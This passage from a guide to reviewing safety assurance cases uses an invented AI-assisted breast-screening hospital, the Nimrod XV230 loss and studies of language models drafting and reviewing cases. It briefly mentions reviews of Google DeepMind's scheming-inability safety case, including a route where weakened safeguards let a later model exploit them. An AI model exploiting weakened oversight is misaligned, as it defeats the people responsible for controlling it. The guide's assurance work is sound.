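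1. The authors have recorded each assumption about behaviour and the conditions under which it should hold. Post and colleagues use two diagrams to find these assumptions, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram. Assessors consider a variety of scenarios and judge how well features of the design help people to anticipate events and stay in control.
2. Each assumption has an indicator, something staff can measure that would change if the assumption became false. The number of complaints from radiologists would be a poor indicator of automation bias, since people who trust the software too much have no reason to complain.
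3. Each indicator has a threshold, which the authors set before they see the data. Otherwise managers can explain away each small rise.
4. A named person has to act when an indicator crosses its threshold, and the case says what that person will do. This duty needs the same authority, information, time, skill and incentive as any other.
5. The authors revise the case. Post and colleagues recommend repeating their process at planned times to update the evidence, and also whenever a signal suggests that something needs revising.

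For the revision itself, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer a template for autonomous systems that change over time, part of a set of model safety arguments they wrote for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It divides the argument into claims that the agreed changes are adequate, that engineers implement them adequately and deploy them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. It also lists its own defeaters. The templates are meant to be adapted, so a hospital could apply the same claims to a new reading target or a new rule for unmarked images.

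A template for agreed changes helps only after somebody has noticed the need for one. Radiologists who gradually spend less time on unmarked images never formally propose that change. The reviewer should therefore check the indicators first, and ask for an example of one that led to a change in the case. If the case has never changed in years of use, either nobody has been checking its original assumptions or they were unusually good.

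### Detecting a change in the breast-screening example

Suppose the invented hospital keeps using its software after the planted-error test, even though the expected 8.4 missed cancers exceed its limit of 6, because unaided radiologists would miss 16. Over the next few years, the radiologists come to trust the software more and search unmarked images less thoroughly. Their conditional miss rate rises from 60% to 80%. The share of all cancers missed is then:

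0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125

This is 10.0 of the 80 cancers, 1.6 more than before.

The hospital would probably not notice this in its records, because it screens 10,000 women a year and the software leaves only 8 cancers unmarked. The expected number of these that radiologists miss rises from 4.8 to 6.4, but the actual number varies by chance. There is a 27% chance that a year at the new rate would have no more misses than a year at the old rate.

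The hospital could investigate whenever radiologists miss more than a certain number of cancers. The table shows how well this rule would work with one year's records, and with 40 planted images of cancers that the software fails to mark.

| The hospital investigates if radiologists miss | Chance of a false alarm (rate still 60%) | Chance of detecting the rise (rate now 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 unmarked cancers in a year | 2% | 17% |
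| 7 or more of the 8 | 11% | 50% |
| 6 or more of the 8 | 32% | 80% |
| 30 or more of 40 planted cancers | 4% | 84% |

With one year's records, the hospital can have few false alarms or a good chance of detecting the rise, but not both. The total number of missed cancers is no more informative, because it rises by 1.6 and chance alone gives it a standard deviation of about 3.

Even these records would arrive late, because some missed cancers are found only after more than a year. Until then, the hospital doesn't know how many cancers the software left unmarked.

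Forty unmarked cancers would take five years to occur naturally. If the hospital plants one in every 100 examinations, radiologists will read 40 in 4,000 examinations, or about five months. The figures in the table assume the original 60% is exact, although it came from a test with its own margin of error. Without that assumption, comparing two planted tests would require about 82 images in each for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. At one in every 100 examinations, each test would last about ten months.

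The planted images belong in a wider monitoring plan. Here are four of its entries, with invented thresholds:

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Who acts, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists miss no more than 60% of unmarked cancers | Planted images, read with the software | 30 or more missed out of 40 | The board decides within a week whether to suspend the software |
| Radiologists keep their unaided skill | Stored images of cancers, read with the software off | 30 or more missed out of 100 | The lead radiologist schedules practice without the software |
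| Radiologists examine unmarked images in full | Median time spent on an unmarked image | 20% shorter than in the trial | The head of screening lowers the reading target |
| Radiographers take as much care as before | Share of images that the software rejects | Half as many again as in the first three months | The lead radiographer reviews a sample of rejected images |

The first threshold detects a further rise in the conditional miss rate but does not make the present rate acceptable, since the hospital needs a rate of 30% or less to meet its limit. The third indicator is available every day but can mislead, because radiologists may also become faster as they get better at the work. It can therefore justify running a planted test earlier but cannot replace the test.

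The first two entries follow a recommendation from van de Sande and colleagues to audit performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular work or simulation with the AI off. Unaided skill matters most when the software is unavailable. If the radiologists' unaided detection fell by about a fifth, as it did in the Polish bowel examinations, they would miss about 30 of the 80 cancers without the software, instead of 16. Bowel examinations are a poor guide to the size of the effect in breast screening, but the calculation shows why the hospital cannot assume that switching the software off would always restore its old results.

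The planted images should be about equally difficult in every test, or the hospital could mistake a harder set of images for a change in its radiologists' behaviour. After each software update, the hospital should run a separate test with cancers that the new version fails to mark.

Regularly planting images may itself keep radiologists more alert. If the hospital later stopped doing so to save time, radiologists might search less carefully, and the miss rate it measured would no longer apply. A case that relies on such a test should therefore make continued planting a condition of its claim.

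## Bias in writing and reviewing the case

The checks described so far work only if somebody carries them out and reports the results. The people who write a case decide which evidence goes into it, and they usually want it to pass. Reviewers may want the same, or may have little reason to search hard for faults. In the breast-screening example, the writers could have arrived at 5.2 missed cancers without falsifying anything, simply by ending their search once they had a figure below 6.

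### How authors come to favour their own conclusion

Confirmation bias is often unconscious, so even honest authors may look mainly for evidence that supports what they already believe. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group notes that authors may also scrutinise only unwelcome evidence, or misread data because they expect a certain result. It adds that authors who have worked on a case for years may dismiss new evidence, such as a rising number of failures in service, because it conflicts with an earlier calculation.

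Writing the case late makes bias worse. Hawkins explains that once the system is finished, the case can no longer influence the design, and its writers are under more pressure to show that the system is safe. A company may also produce the case only to satisfy a rule. Its writers then have little reason to look for hazards, and the case is likely to go unused.

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine practitioners and researchers for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* Some worried that manufacturers could overlook or omit safety problems because assurance cases leave so much to them. Seven advised starting the case early and updating it often. Seven also recommended a stronger analysis process that involves a wider range of people, including outside reviewers. The group was small and recruited partly through personal contacts,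 and the study did not test whether the advice works.

Selecting favourable evidence can greatly change the numbers in a case. Suppose the invented hospital's radiologists really dismiss 8% of the cancers that the software marks, instead of the 5% stated in the case. With the case's other figures unchanged, they would miss 7.4 cancers, over the limit of 6. The hospital tests the dismissal rate in trials with 100 marked cancers each, and the case passes if radiologists dismiss no more than 6 of them.

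| Evidence that the authors use | Chance that the case wrongly passes |
|---|---|
| One trial | 30% |
| The most favourable of four trials | 76% |
| All four trials combined | 8% |

People who write an assurance case might sincerely believe they had good reasons for leaving out three trials, for example because a trainee took part in one and the screens were faulty in another. A reviewer should therefore ask for a list of every trial and analysis that anyone started, with the reason for each omission.

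### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The British government commissioned a review from the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who later described his findings to nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). According to the speech, fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Design changes from the 1960s onwards had created the danger.

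The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and that the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

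BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Some were both, including the most important one, a fire around the hot duct (hazard H73). The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, also criticises the company for giving the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression, at handover meetings in 2004, that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off.

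The project team and QinetiQ did too little to check BAE Systems' work. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge without adequate supervision, and did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. The sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The ministry accepted the work with little review or challenge. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the review's finding that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked "intelligent questions".

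The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods could have provided another check. But none of the operators or engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, helped to draw up the case, and very few knew it existed.

Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft were "safe anyway" because they had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than they thought, because even 30 years without a fire of this kind would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every ten years. The aircraft were also ageing and flying more demanding missions than before.

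Confirmation bias was only part of the problem. It is unconscious, so it does not explain why a customer was misled, and the review also blamed incompetence and cynicism. Haddon-Cave found that managers had fewer resources and growing demands between 1998 and 2006. They did not monitor trends in fuel leaks, according to the extract in UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*. But the belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway helps to explain why people accepted unfinished work. If they expected the analysis to confirm this, they would have seen an open hazard as unfinished paperwork.

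Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports BAE Systems' response that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined". Even if the exact source of the fuel is uncertain, hazard H73 was already on the company's own list, so preventing the fire only required someone to finish assessing it.

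A reviewer can spot this kind of gap without being an engineer. The quickest check is to open the hazard log before reading the argument, count the entries that nobody has closed or classified, and ask who has accepted each of the most serious ones.

Before the Nimrod case, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard that railway companies relied too much on consultants to write their safety cases, and that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice. Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write their own cases, with a major role for operators and maintainers, and call them "Risk Cases" to remind authors that their job is to manage risk.

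Under these recommendations, the people who know the system best would help write the case. In the screening hospital, a radiologist could have told the authors at the start that nobody has time to examine every unmarked image in full. But in-house authors can still be biased, since a hospital that wants to use the software has as much interest in a favourable answer as the supplier does.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

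Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias because their authors set out to show that a system is safe. In her view, certification should try to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave similarly worries that authors can easily work backwards from the answer, since the box at the top of a GSN diagram states that the equipment is safe.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group accepts much of this. It points out that British regulators of military and civil aviation define a safety case as an argument that something is safe, while the Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for a description of the risks and of the reasonable measures against them. The group compares an ordinary safety case to a trial in which the court hears only the defence. But it thinks looking only for reasons a system is unsafe would replace one bias with another, so it wants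 authors to argue both sides, in either one document or two.

The group also maintains that a case can succeed without establishing its top claim. If a well-made case shows that a system does not yet meet its safety target, the decision-maker has learned something important. By this standard, the breast-screening authors would have done a good job if they had reported 8.4 missed cancers and advised the hospital not to go ahead. A reviewer can find out whether an organisation really accepts this by asking for the last case that led it to delay or cancel something.

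John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose advice Haddon-Cave endorses, suggest changing the top claim from "the system is safe" to "the risks are controlled". This might lead authors to begin with a list of risks. But they can look for supporting evidence just as selectively under the new wording, so the change is unlikely to be enough by itself.

Hawkins replies with a change to the working method. He sees no need for new notations or tools, and asks authors to attack their own argument while they are building it. His method has six stages:

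1. Develop one level of the argument about how the system's risks are controlled.
2. List the significant ways in which that level could be wrong.
3. Decide how to deal with each of these challenges.
4. Carry out those decisions, then return to the first stage for the next level.
5. Have people who did not help to write the case review it.
6. Monitor the system in use and update the case.

The authors can respond to a challenge in five ways. In the breast-screening case, an obvious challenge is that the reading target may not leave radiologists time to examine every image in full. The hospital could:

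- rebut the challenge, with records showing that radiologists do have enough time
- change the system or the argument, for example by lowering the reading target
- add an argument for trusting the evidence, such as an explanation of how staff recorded reading times
- add an argument about daily operation, with rotas and audits to show that the hospital keeps enough radiologists on duty
- monitor the assumption, for example with planted images.

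Hawkins recommends keeping a record of challenges and answers, even after the authors have dealt with them. Readers can then see which doubts the authors considered, and a reviewer can tell whether a case has no serious objections or its authors never looked for any.

His own example, an insulin pump, shows both the value and the limits of self-criticism. The authors learn that patients have had allergic reactions to the materials in these pumps, so they add this missing hazard to their log. They also consider whether someone might make a pump unsafe by modifying it, but reject this objection because their own tests show that the pumps are tamper-proof. They may be right, but they are judging an objection to their own argument. Outside review in the fifth stage is supposed to catch mistakes in such judgements.

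Hawkins has so far illustrated the method only on this simplified pump, and he leaves tests on more complex systems and by other developers for later. We therefore don't know whether teams that use it find more hazards. Still, it answers Leveson better than a new definition does, because it requires authors to produce objections that a reviewer can examine.

### What makes a reviewer independent

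Hawkins defines independent reviewers as people who were not actively involved in developing the case, whether they work for the same organisation or for another. That is a useful minimum, but QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser and still did not ask the right questions. A reviewer also needs to be free to reject the case and able to find the reasons for doing so. Four things affect this:

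- Pay: who pays the reviewer, and would a rejection cost the reviewer money or future work?
- Career: does anyone who wants the case to pass decide on the reviewer's promotion or next job?
- Access: can the reviewer choose which documents to read, talk to users and watch them work, or only see what the authors provide?
- First judgement: did the reviewer write down doubts before hearing the authors' explanation or reading another reviewer's opinion?

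Three people might review the invented hospital's case:

| Reviewer | Pay | Career | Access | First judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant hired by the software supplier | The supplier, which may offer more work | Depends on a good name among suppliers | Documents that the supplier selects | Comes after the supplier's presentation |
| The hospital's own physicist | The hospital | The head of screening writes the yearly appraisal | Everything in the hospital | Influenced by having helped to plan the trial |
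| A radiologist from another hospital | A fixed fee from a national body | Unaffected | All the documents, and two days in the reading room | Written before meeting the authors |

The visiting radiologist is the most independent but knows the least about this hospital. The physicist could supply the missing knowledge as a witness, without voting on whether the case passes. The consultant may be highly competent, but the hospital should not count the consultant's review as independent.

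A reviewer who works closely with the authors sees more evidence but can lose independence by absorbing their view of what matters. Reviewers can keep much of both the access and the independence by first reading the case alone, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case did, and then asking the authors for documents and explanations. The written record of their first doubts then shows which ones they later dropped, and why.

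Independence alone does not make someone good at finding faults. Haddon-Cave recommends Kelly's list of common traps in safety cases. In it, Kelly observes that a case needs people skilled at challenging its assumptions as well as people skilled at building it, and that the challengers are too often missing. A visiting radiologist who has never reviewed an assurance case might therefore need to work with a safety engineer.

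A reviewer's approval is only evidence that a case is sound if that reviewer would have rejected an unsound one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of the cases a hospital receives are sound, and that two reviewers each approve 95% of the sound ones. One of them also approves 80% of the unsound cases, and the other approves 30%. After an approval from the first reviewer, the chance that the case is sound is:

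(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 73%

This is hardly better than the 70% before the review. An approval from the second reviewer raises it to 88%. Nobody will know these rates exactly, but the hospital can ask how many cases a reviewer has rejected or sent back, and why.

A critical report is some evidence that its reviewers felt free to criticise. Some of the Nimrod review's staff were seconded from the Ministry of Defence, one of the organisations under investigation. The London Review of Books nevertheless judged that the review's conclusions, and its willingness to name people, left no doubt about its independence. This kind of evidence is available only after a review, so an organisation choosing reviewers still has to consider how their pay, careers and access might affect their independence.

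### AI tools that write and review cases

Assurance cases can be very long. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system may have more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Language models could write and check these documents much faster than people can. But someone who uses a language model may get a persuasive document without having looked any harder for hazards.

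In a 2025 assessment for NASA, Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman examined proposals to use language models in assurance cases. Bloomfield reports that they criticised the lack of a rationale for doing so. In response to this kind of criticism, he and his colleagues stated each benefit they expected from automation, such as fewer errors or faster production, as a separate hypothesis and then looked for defeaters to it.

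#### Translating claims into logic

In his 2025 talk on AI and assurance cases, Bloomfield reported a trial of one small task. Google's Gemini Pro translated 285 claims from real safety cases into short subject-verb-object statements so that logic software could process them. It then turned each statement back into ordinary English for comparison with the original.

| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
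| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Small differences, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning altered or lost | 36 | 13% |

The losses can matter greatly to a socio-technical review. The model reduced the phrase "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities", which removed any mention of people. In another claim, it dropped the words "necessary to support safe operations".

The breast-screening case has six claims, including the top claim and the two side claims. If each had the same 13% chance of error as in the trial, and the errors were independent, there would be only a 44% chance that all six kept their meaning.

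Translating the statements back into English exposes many errors but not all. Some of the originals were only phrases, such as "threat assessment by system architecture". If the authors meant only that somebody had performed the assessment, but the model took the phrase to mean that the assessment was adequate, the English version would repeat the mistake and look consistent. People therefore have to compare the logical statement with the original. Bloomfield expects clearer instructions and a richer logical language to reduce the losses in translation.

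#### Reviewing whole cases

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could review assurance cases. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) reviewed four published cases for two car systems, a painkiller pump and a messaging server. The researchers used four review criteria and three kinds of instruction, and ran every combination five times, which gave 960 reviews. Each review scored a case from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect).

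The models gave similar scores on average but did not agree about individual cases. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was below 0 in nine of the twelve combinations of criterion and instruction and never above 0.15. Kappa gives no credit for close scores, such as 3 and 4, so it may overstate the models' disagreement. Even so, these results give no reason to treat one model's score as a verdict on a case.

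The models found real faults, such as a claim about pump overdoses that had no supporting evidence. They also reported faults that did not exist. In the same case, two claims shared a label, and Gemini reported that neither had support, although one did. All four models overlooked some obviously unfinished claims. They gave more specific and useful answers when they had step-by-step instructions, but usually struggled to judge whether a case contained enough information, because they had not seen the documents it referred to.

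The share of faults the models caught is unknown because there was no agreed list of the faults in each case. One co-author rated all 960 reviews, using guidelines agreed with another. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better. Anyone who wants to rely on a model should test it on cases with known faults, including faults in assumptions about people, and give it the supporting documents.

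Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed, but people who check an AI's review are themselves open to automation bias.

#### Why two models are not two independent reviewers

Bloomfield also asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters for claims in the report of an engineering project, and compared the lists. Both models listed the main technical risks, such as unsound tools and incomplete requirements. Gemini also listed doubts about the logic of the assurance case, while ChatGPT included the risk that people would misunderstand the results or trust the tools too much. Neither found the defeater Bloomfield considered most important, though they found the general class it belonged to.

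Using both models produced a wider range of doubts than using one, so a second model can be worth having. But Bloomfield warns that the models' training data have problems in common, which makes their lists of doubts less independent than they look. The models learned from much of the same writing, even if separate companies built them. If textbooks, standards and published cases contain little about how radiologists behave under a reading target, both models may overlook the subject.

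The danger is greatest when a reviewer uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many defeaters remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch and tag some fish, release them, and see how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. If two lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ defeaters, and *m* of these appear on both, the estimated total is:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

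Suppose that a case really has 100 defeaters and that each model finds 50 of them. These numbers are invented.

| | On both lists | Found by at least one model | Estimated total | Estimated number left | Real number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models find defeaters independently | 25 | 75 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Models tend to find the same defeaters | 40 | 60 | 62.5 | 2.5 | 40 |

In the second row, the reviewer would think the search was almost complete when 40 defeaters remained to be found. Here, agreement between the models shows only that they miss similar defeaters. Bloomfield tried the formula on his own lists and got a total of about 70 defeaters, but he called the result speculative and did not treat it as meaningful.

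Very long lists of defeaters have drawbacks too. Almost anything can be a defeater, and Bloomfield found that the search could hide important doubts among minor ones, replace thinking and even become "somewhat addictive". A reviewer can reduce the risk of using AI tools by writing down their own doubts first and then asking the models what is missing. A radiographer who takes the images every day may give a more useful second opinion than another model would.

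### Asking people to show what they understand

People often struggle to write a good assurance case, and Bloomfield thinks some of this struggle is useful. Authors who have to work out why a system is safe learn where it might not be. If an AI tool writes the argument for them, they may not gain that understanding, even if the document is better than their own would have been.

Bloomfield (2026) proposes that organisations check understanding directly. He draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argues that understanding a subject means being able to use what one knows to reason, explain and act. Someone can repeat a safety case word for word without being able to do any of these.

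He suggests two documents. An Understanding Basis would explain why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision, and what could change that judgement. In a Personal Understanding Statement, each person with a role in the decision would set out their understanding of the system, the evidence for and against it, and the remaining doubts, in a form that others can challenge.

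The process would include deliberate pauses, which Bloomfield calls "designed friction". At these points, reviewers would have to question a difficult step of the reasoning before they could continue. He also suggests three ways of testing them:

- Give them plausible AI-generated material that contains a logical flaw, and see whether they notice it.
- Ask them to retell a formal argument as a coherent story.
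- Take away their AI tools and ask them to defend the conclusion.

A board member at the breast-screening hospital might have to explain, without notes, why the case uses a miss rate of 20% for unmarked cancers. Someone who understood the case would know that the figure comes from radiologists working without the software, and that the total exceeds 6 if the real rate is above 30%. Someone who had only read the summary might reply that the trials were successful.

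Bloomfield describes the proposal as preliminary work in progress and says that no trials have yet tested its benefits and burdens. The statements could also become the kind of paperwork they are meant to prevent. A busy manager might have an AI tool write one, so a conversation with an informed critic is probably a better test than a signed form.

As with planted images, the organisation must remove the planted flaws before anyone relies on the case. A short test is also imprecise. If a reviewer finds 6 of 10 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such flaws this reviewer would find runs from 26% to 88%. Such a test can reveal that someone is approving documents without reading them closely, but telling a good reviewer from an average one would take many more planted flaws.

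## From recorded doubts to a decision

By the end of the seven checks, a reviewer has a list of observations, such as "the radiologists seemed rushed" or "both tests used the supplier's scoring program". Authors can't answer remarks like these, and a hospital can't base a decision on them, until the reviewer turns each one into a defeater with four parts:

- Target: the claim, step of reasoning or piece of evidence that it attacks.
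- Doubt: how the target could be wrong. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, write doubts as clauses that begin with "unless". A drone's battery has enough charge to complete the flight, for example, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated.
- Resolution: the evidence or change that would settle the doubt.
- Effect: what happens to the conclusion if the doubt is correct.

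The remark about rushed radiologists casts doubt on side claim 4 of the breast-screening case, that a radiologist examines every image in full. The doubt is "unless the reading target leaves too little time for unmarked images". Comparing records of how long radiologists spend on such images with the times in the trial would help to settle it. If radiologists miss 90% of the unmarked cancers on images they hurry through, and 20% of those on other images, the case fails once more than one in seven of the unmarked cancers are on hurried images.

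A reviewer can often judge the possible effect before anyone collects new evidence, by working out how far a figure could rise before the total exceeds the limit of 6. In this table, one figure changes at a time while the other two stay as the hospital stated them.

| Figure in the case | Stated value | Highest value that keeps the total within 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the software fails to mark | 10% | 16.7% |
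| Unmarked cancers that radiologists miss | 20% | 30% |
| Marked cancers that radiologists dismiss | 5% | 6.1% |

The dismissal rate has the least room for error because it applies to 72 of the 80 cancers. A trial that found a rate of exactly 5% would need about 1,500 marked cancers to keep the upper end of its 95% confidence interval below 6.1%. Without the table, a reviewer might have passed over the dismissal rate, because it comes from a trial with the software and looks the best supported of the three figures. Barrett and colleagues, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend dealing with the most significant defeaters first, and a table like this helps reviewers find them.

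### Kinds of defeater

Many engineers distinguish only rebutting and undercutting defeaters, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) does. Eliminative argumentation, which builds confidence in a claim by removing reasons to doubt it, also separates doubts about evidence from doubts about reasoning. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) defines an undermining defeater as a reason why evidence might be unreliable, and an undercutting defeater as a flaw in the reasoning, so that the conclusion could be false even if the evidence is correct. The hospital's records of missed cancers are open to both kinds of doubt. They may be incomplete, because some cancers are discovered only after more than a year, and they describe radiologists working without the software.

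The distinction helps the reviewer ask for the right remedy. Following women for longer would make the records more complete, but it would not turn them into evidence about radiologists who use the software. The authors can answer a rebutting defeater only by showing that the contrary evidence is wrong, changing the system or withdrawing the claim.

Gohar and colleagues offer a more detailed classification that reviewers can use as a checklist. They searched two decades of literature and collected defeaters from ten papers containing six safety arguments, including some of their own work on drones. Their seven categories include logical fallacies, contextual defeaters (the system's surroundings differ from those assumed in the argument) and doubts about the validity of evidence. One of the fallacies is arguing from ignorance, which means treating a claim as true because nobody has shown it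 to be false. The belief that the Nimrods were "safe anyway" fits that description.

The checklist needs additions for a socio-technical review. It has a single entry for human error among the contextual defeaters, and the example is a pilot who miscalculates the length of a mission. That entry would not prompt a reviewer to ask whether the pilot had time to do the calculation or the authority to cancel the flight. Gohar and colleagues warn that a list drawn from published cases may reinforce familiar kinds of doubt and overlook new ones.

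### Searching the whole argument

In eliminative argumentation, the reviewer asks why each claim might be false, why each piece of evidence might be unreliable, and why the conclusion of each step might not follow. The reviewer can also challenge the replies to these doubts. Suppose the hospital answers the doubt about rushed radiologists with records showing that they spend as long on unmarked images as they did in the trial. The reviewer can object that an average may hide shorter times on the busiest days, and the hospital can then produce the figures for those days.

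A branch of this exchange ends when nobody has a credible objection left. A branch about a step of reasoning can end with the label "Is OK" if the conclusion follows from the premises by definition, because there is then nothing to undercut.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a practical way to divide this work. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, examined every element, and criticised each other's findings. They wrote the defeaters onto the diagram of the argument so that anyone could see where the doubts clustered.

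Some engineers measure confidence by counting defeaters. A case with 11 of its 12 defeaters resolved scores 11|12, which they call a Baconian probability. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, stress that this is not a probability in the usual sense. Reading 11|12 as 92% confidence would be a mistake, because the twelfth defeater might be the planted-error test, which is enough to defeat the breast-screening case by itself.

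Engineers also disagree about whether resolving a defeater should make anyone more confident than before they thought of it. On what Diemert and colleagues call the deductive view, resolving it only restores the earlier level of confidence. On the defeasible view, the case's authors deserve some credit for finding and answering the objection. This view is reasonable when the search was thorough, since a case that has survived serious criticism is better tested than one that nobody has criticised. But authors can earn the same credit by inventing weak objections and answering them, so a reviewer should give credit for how difficult the objections were, not how many there were.

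Whichever view a reviewer takes, open defeaters block approval. Barrett and colleagues treat a case as incomplete until its authors have dismissed each potential defeater or someone has accepted it as a residual doubt.

### Defeater Cards

Reviewers often record defeaters badly. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that some published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers on assurance cases and related kinds of documentation, and drew up 16 criteria for a good record, such as stating the doubt's source, its assumptions and the risk that remains after the remedy. They then designed a one-page card with basic details, such as version and status, followed by the questions what, why, who, when, where and how.

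One of the two worked examples concerns a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight and must avoid other aircraft. The safety case relied on the assumption that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. According to the card, badly calibrated sensors can all be wrong together, and combining them then makes detection less reliable. The drone took evasive action late in two of eight test flights. The remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. But the card also lists radar clutter and partly hidden objects as causes, and limiting the camera's angle would do little about those. A reader can notice this mismatch because the doubt and the remedy are on the same page.

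Here is a shortened card for the breast-screening case, with invented entries.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Open |
| What | Claim 2, that radiologists miss 20% of unmarked cancers. They may search less carefully when the software has marked nothing |
| Why | The 20% comes from radiologists working without the software. The case fails if the real rate is above 30% |
| Who | Found by a visiting radiologist and a safety engineer |
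| When | Whenever the software is on, and perhaps more often as radiologists get used to it |
| Where | Unmarked images in the reading room |
| How | Lower the reading target, then repeat the planted-error test |
| Residual risk | Radiologists miss 40% of these cancers even without the software, which gives a total of 6.8 |
| Accepted by | Nobody yet |

The last row is an addition to the original card, which records the expertise of the people who raised and examined the doubt. The card's designers advise leaving out personal identifiers, which protects reviewers' privacy, but a residual doubt also needs a named person who has accepted it.

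The evidence for the cards is slight. Gohar and colleagues filled in the cards themselves for both examples, the drone and a molecular program (a set of DNA reactions designed to carry out logical steps). They have published twelve more cards from seven systems and leave user studies for later. The examples show that the format suits very different systems, but not that reviewers who use it find more faults or make better decisions. They warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills in many cards about minor problems and leaves out the serious ones. They recommend trying the cards first where one team builds a system and another maintains it, since the second team cannot rely on memory. The screening hospital and its software supplier are in a similar position.

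### Building a counter-case

Defeaters are easy to dismiss one at a time. Defenders of the screening case might reply that the planted-error test was artificial, that shared difficulty adds only 1.6 missed cancers and that the reading target is under review. A counter-case makes them answer the related doubts together.

To build one, the reviewer first groups the defeaters that bear on the same important claim. The next choice is between arguing that the claim is false and arguing that the authors have not supported it. Showing that it is unsupported takes less evidence, and the three counter-cases against Google DeepMind's case went no further than that. For the hospital, a reviewer can argue that the top claim is false:

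- Counter-claim: radiologists working with the software miss on average more than 6 cancers in every 10,000 women screened.
  - The software leaves 8 of the 80 cancers unmarked. The hospital's own case says so.
  - Radiologists working with the software miss more than 30% of these. The planted-error test found 60%.
  - They dismiss at least 5% of the 72 marked cancers. The hospital's own case says so.

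The counter-case holds if the rate is above 30%, and the test found 60%. If the test had 97 readings of different cancers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 69%, and the total would be between 7.6 and 9.1. Chance alone would be unlikely to explain the result, so the hospital would have to find a serious fault in the test to rebut the counter-case.

The reviewer should then challenge the counter-case as they did the original. Perhaps the planted cancers were harder to see than the ones the software usually misses, or the real dismissal rate is below 5%. If the dismissal rate were 1.7% or lower, the total would be within 6 even with the 60% miss rate. The authors may have evidence on both points, so they should see the counter-case before the reviewer reaches a verdict.

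### What each method finds and costs

A defeater search starts from the written argument, so it can overlook a hazard missing from that argument. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson, starts from the system. According to *Secure by design through integrated security, safety and human factors*, analysts using STPA model who or what controls each part of a system and the feedback these controllers receive, and look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because the controller fails to take it, takes it in the wrong situation, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon.

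At the screening hospital, suspending the software is a control action that only the board can take, and the board learns of some missed cancers more than a year late. An STPA diagram would show this slow feedback even if the safety case never mentioned suspension. *Secure by design* also proposes linking each unsafe action to steps of the task and to conditions such as fatigue and workload. At the hospital, this would connect a late or missing recall to the reading target.

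The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case analysed how harm could arise, though they did not carry out a full STPA. They found two-stage routes to harm. In one, staff rely too much on AI and the company's safeguards gradually weaken, then a later model exploits the weakness. A reviewer who examined only the argument about the present model might have missed this route, so the analysis shows the value of starting from the system.

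The table compares the methods. It rests on how they work, because no trial behind it has compared them on the same case.

| Method | What it is good at finding | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Familiar gaps, such as a missing expiry date | Problems that nobody put on the list | Low: one person can use it |
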